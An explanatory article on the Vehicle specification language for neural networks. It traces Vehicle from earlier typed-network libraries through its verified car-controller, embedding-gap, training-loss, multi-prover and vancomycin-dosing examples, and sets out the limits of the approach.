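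Requiring the class to stay the same is the easiest definition to explain to a user but the most awkward to train for. The class stays constant as the weights change slightly and then jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. An engineer has to train for a substitute, such as a larger margin, and then verify the network against the original definition. If the substitute is a poor match, the network can do well in training and still fail the type check.

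## From the two libraries to Vehicle, 2021 to 2026

Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya, who wrote the 2020 paper with two others, went on to develop Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks. Its compiler translates each statement for other tools, which train the network, verify it, or use the result in a larger proof. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Vehicle*, the code repository dates from 22 February 2021, less than three months after StarChild and Lazuli were presented.

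Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues described an early version of Vehicle in a 2022 paper, *Vehicle*. Matthew Daggitt, the first author, worked at Heriot-Watt and had not co-written the 2020 paper. A research grant called AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction) funded the work, and its name resembles the 2020 paper's title. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues published a second paper called *Vehicle* in 2025. Its contribution statement credits Daggitt and Kokke with the implementation, helped by Atkey and Natalia Slusarz, and includes Komendantskaya among those credited with the ideas.

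These records show that the projects shared a team and subject, but not that any code carried over. The 2022 paper does not cite the 2020 one. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Daggitt and Komendantskaya, do cite the 2020 paper, treating StarChild and Lazuli as evidence that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult. Their ideal is a single language for training networks, stating properties and proving them, but they recommend a compiler that hands parts of the work to existing tools as a more realistic short-term goal.

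Vehicle keeps the typed functional language and the short, readable properties. As in StarChild, the types record sizes, so the type checker rejects a reference to the sixth input of a five-input network. But the programmer now writes the property as a true-or-false expression labelled for verification, rather than as part of the network's type, and the type checker no longer proves it.

The network stays outside the language, in a file in the standard ONNX format. The specification contains only its name and type, such as

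controller : Tensor Real [2] → Tensor Real [1]

for a function from two real numbers to one. The user supplies the file when running the compiler, and Marabou does the proof instead of Z3. Nobody has to rewrite the weights in F*, although the training program still has to export the network to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that this conversion is largely manual and unverified.

### Keeping a car on the road

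The 2022 paper's example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c(x, y) in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

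Suppose the car was at position q one step ago and is now at p. It has just moved by p − q, which is its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. In the next step it moves by the same amount, plus the controller's correction and the change w in the wind:

next position = p + (p − q) + c(x, y) + w = 2p − q + c(x, y) + w.

The controller has only the readings x = p + e′ and y = q + e, where e′ and e are the sensor errors. Substituting them gives

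next position = d − 2e′ + e + w, where d = c(x, y) + 2x − y.

The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25, and the wind at most 1. If the controller keeps d strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 from the centre, which is the edge of the road.

The car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind, so the first step is safe. Whenever two successive positions are on the road, both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. The controller therefore has to satisfy

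|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

and the next position is then on the road too. By induction, the car stays there for any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this argument in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, and left the condition on the controller to Marabou.

Their controller was a network with over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou proved the condition in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop. They describe this as an improvement of three orders of magnitude over earlier theorem-prover proofs about systems containing neural networks, but call the network's size "complete overkill" for the task. The problem does not need a network, because the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x makes d exactly zero.

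The network is also easier to verify than its 20,000 nodes suggest, because it has only two inputs. In a single layer of n ReLU neurons, each neuron switches between its two cases along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 128 neurons that is 8,257 regions, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ combinations for the digit classifier with its 784 inputs. The example shows that a theorem prover can use a proof about a network too large to represent inside the prover, but not that Marabou could verify an image classifier of the same size.

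### Linking the proof to the network file

Agda never receives the network's weights. The code that Vehicle generates declares the network as a postulate, a function that Agda assumes to exist without having its definition. The code also contains a command in place of the proof of the controller's condition. This command calls Vehicle to check whether Marabou has proved the condition.

Running Marabou at every check would make Agda unusable, since Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute. Vehicle therefore stores Marabou's answer with a hash of the network file, a short code computed from the file's contents. At each recheck, Vehicle computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If someone has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

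StarChild had no such check. But Vehicle did not protect the generated Agda file in the same way. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a careless or malicious user could change the statement in that file without Vehicle detecting it.

### The embedding gap

Networks usually work best when their inputs are scaled to a small standard range. In the later version of the car example, the network receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of positions between −4 and 4. The specification includes the conversion, x₀ = (x + 4)/8 for the current reading and x₁ = (y + 4)/8 for the previous one. The user still states the property in the original units.

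Marabou needs the property in terms of x₀, x₁ and the network's output y₀. The compiler substitutes x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, which gives

2x − y = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

The condition −1.25 < y₀ + 2x − y < 1.25 therefore becomes

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ < 5.25.

Marabou searches for counterexamples, so Vehicle produces one query for each way in which the condition can fail:

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75
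- −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25

Both queries limit x₀ and x₁ to values from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which correspond to positions from −3.25 to 3.25. If neither query has a solution, the controller satisfies the original condition. An engineer who knows the car would recognise 3.25 and 1.25 but could hardly check 0.09375 and −5.25 by reading them.

In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues put this step into a general scheme. A program s uses a network f, with a function E that converts meaningful inputs into the network's numbers and a function U that converts the outputs back. To prove that the whole program has a property Ψ, they look for a property Φ in meaningful units and a property Ξ of the bare network, and prove three lemmas:

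1. For every function h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.
2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ(U ∘ g ∘ E) holds.
3. Ξ(f) holds.

For the car, the first lemma is the induction in Agda, and the third is Marabou's result. The second is that a network for which neither query has a solution satisfies the condition in the original units. Network verifiers are not designed to reason about arbitrary conversions, and in a theorem prover someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Vehicle closes it by deriving Ξ automatically from Φ and the conversions.

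The gap is wider when the original values are not numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. A query can list the two values as alternatives, but each choice makes the proof require much more computation. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1, but the verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither yes nor no.

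When Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to the original units. Vehicle's tutorial shows this with one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which should not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The printed counterexample has an intruder heading of 3.09999732 radians, just below the property's minimum of 3.10, probably because of rounding. A careful user would rerun it at exactly 3.10 before concluding that the network is unsafe.

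### Training from the same statement

Vehicle can also turn a specification into a loss function, using a differentiable logic. This is a set of rules that replaces true and false with a number measuring how badly a condition fails. Under the rules called DL2, one of five sets that Vehicle supports, a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and "and" becomes addition. Leaving aside the difference between < and ≤, the car's condition becomes the penalty

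max(0, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| − 1.25).

The penalty is 0.75 if the expression inside the bars equals 2, and zero if it equals 0.5. An engineer practising continuous verification would otherwise have to write this kind of penalty by hand.

Writing the loss function by hand is error-prone, as illustrated by a listing in *Vehicle*, a 2024 draft by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues. The sample loss function multiplies the penalty for values below −1.25 by a factor that is zero for every permitted reading, so, taken literally, it would never penalise a controller for such values. The listing also has unmatched brackets, so it is probably a faulty transcription rather than the compiler's real output.

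A single specification also addresses the problem Casadio and colleagues found, that engineers train for one definition of robustness and verify another. The Vehicle team proved in Agda that the loss function and the queries are, in a general sense, logically equivalent. Training still samples only some of the inputs, so Marabou has to check the result. In his June 2026 talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt listed how to treat "for all" correctly in these logics among the open research questions.

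### What Vehicle cannot prove

Vehicle makes Marabou easier to use, but it does not let Marabou prove any new properties. The conditions and the conversions must reduce to linear constraints. Vehicle's robustness example for handwritten digits therefore lets each pixel change by at most ε, which is a linear constraint. The compiler would reject a limit on Euclidean distance because it involves squares.

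It also rejects properties that mix "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every position there is a wind speed at which the controller brakes". A single search for a counterexample can settle a "for all" statement, but this mixed one would require a separate search for every position. Because some specifications are more than 300 lines long, the compiler uses its type checker to trace where the forbidden mix arose and explain it to the user.

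More basically, Vehicle works only if someone can say what the network should do. Daggitt and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply to vision and language, where correctness has no clear definition. Like StarChild, Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

The Agda proof also relies on Marabou's result and Vehicle's translation being correct, since Agda checks the induction but not these. Marabou can produce a proof of its answer, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a verified program to check such proofs in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Using it would remove the need to trust Marabou, though Cordeiro and colleagues note that the exact arithmetic makes checking slower. In 2026, the Vehicle team still described connecting such a checker to Vehicle as future work.

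### CAISAR and a common query format

The main alternative to Vehicle is CAISAR, a platform with a specification language based on WhyML, the language of the Why3 program verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include researchers from both projects, compare the two languages on the same robustness property for handwritten digits. The property takes a few dozen lines in either language and a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB, the basic format that most network verifiers read.

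In CAISAR, the user has to state as a condition that the altered image has the same length as the original, which Vehicle's type for a 28 × 28 image already guarantees. CAISAR worked with many more verifiers but could not export results to a theorem prover. Its example uses floating-point numbers, while Vehicle's uses exact fractions. Cordeiro and colleagues credit Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap and supporting training, and CAISAR with addressing differences between the verified network and the one in use.

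Vehicle's dependence on Marabou should matter less as verifiers adopt a common format. Daggitt and colleagues called for one in 2022, and in 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues criticised the format VNN-LIB because its meaning was not formally defined. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which Daggitt submitted in May, provides a type system and a formal semantics, with a version in Agda to check their consistency. By June, Daggitt was presenting Vehicle as a compiler to VNN-LIB 2.0.

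### Four theorem provers and a drug-dosing network

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues extended Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Kokke is not an author of this paper, but Daggitt's talk lists Kokke among Vehicle's contributors.

In the paper, the researchers defend keeping Vehicle separate from any theorem prover. They contrast this with the common practice of writing specifications in a host language, such as F* or Liquid Haskell, that calls a solver. They argue that the common practice does not suit neural networks because theorem provers struggle to represent large networks and have no connection to training libraries such as PyTorch. An implementation inside one prover would also be useless to people working in another. The drawback of keeping Vehicle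 separate is that users have to trust its compiler and cannot reason about the network's internal structure.

Adding a prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of new code in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for training and verification. The main difficulty was that provers such as Agda distinguish a Boolean, which the prover can calculate, from a proposition, which someone has to prove. "x ≤ 0" can be a Boolean, but a claim about every output of an unseen network has to be a proposition. Vehicle has one type for both, so that machine-learning engineers don't have to make the distinction. The compiler determines which one each expression needs by running its type checker a second time with different rules.

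The researchers proved the car theorem in all four provers, but only the Agda and Rocq versions use the stored hashes. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, a proof therefore does not automatically fail when the network changes.

Their more ambitious example is a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its five inputs are the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and 9,089 weights and biases in total. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

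After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. If doses are far enough apart, all the earlier ones are already wearing off when the next one is given. It is then enough for the network to satisfy

current concentration + peak caused by the new dose ≤ safe limit.

With the values in the published Rocq file, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D, and the limit is 30. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore prescribe up to about 240. The exact peak depends on exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle, so the researchers gave it fractions slightly above and below the true values and proved in Rocq that these are valid bounds. They also used Rocq for the argument about rising and falling concentrations, in a proof of about 1,200 lines.

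Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. It covers unlimited time and a system that changes continuously, whereas automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

The property that Marabou checked differs slightly from the one above because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities. In the published Rocq file, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the dose only has to be below 0.001. Read literally, this allows the concentration to exceed the limit by about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant but falls slightly short of what the theorem requires, unless the device treats such tiny doses as zero.

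The theorem also concerns only overdoses. The researchers trained this network from the specification to show that a network can satisfy it, but a network that never prescribed anything would satisfy it too. The proof does not address whether the doses would cure an infection.
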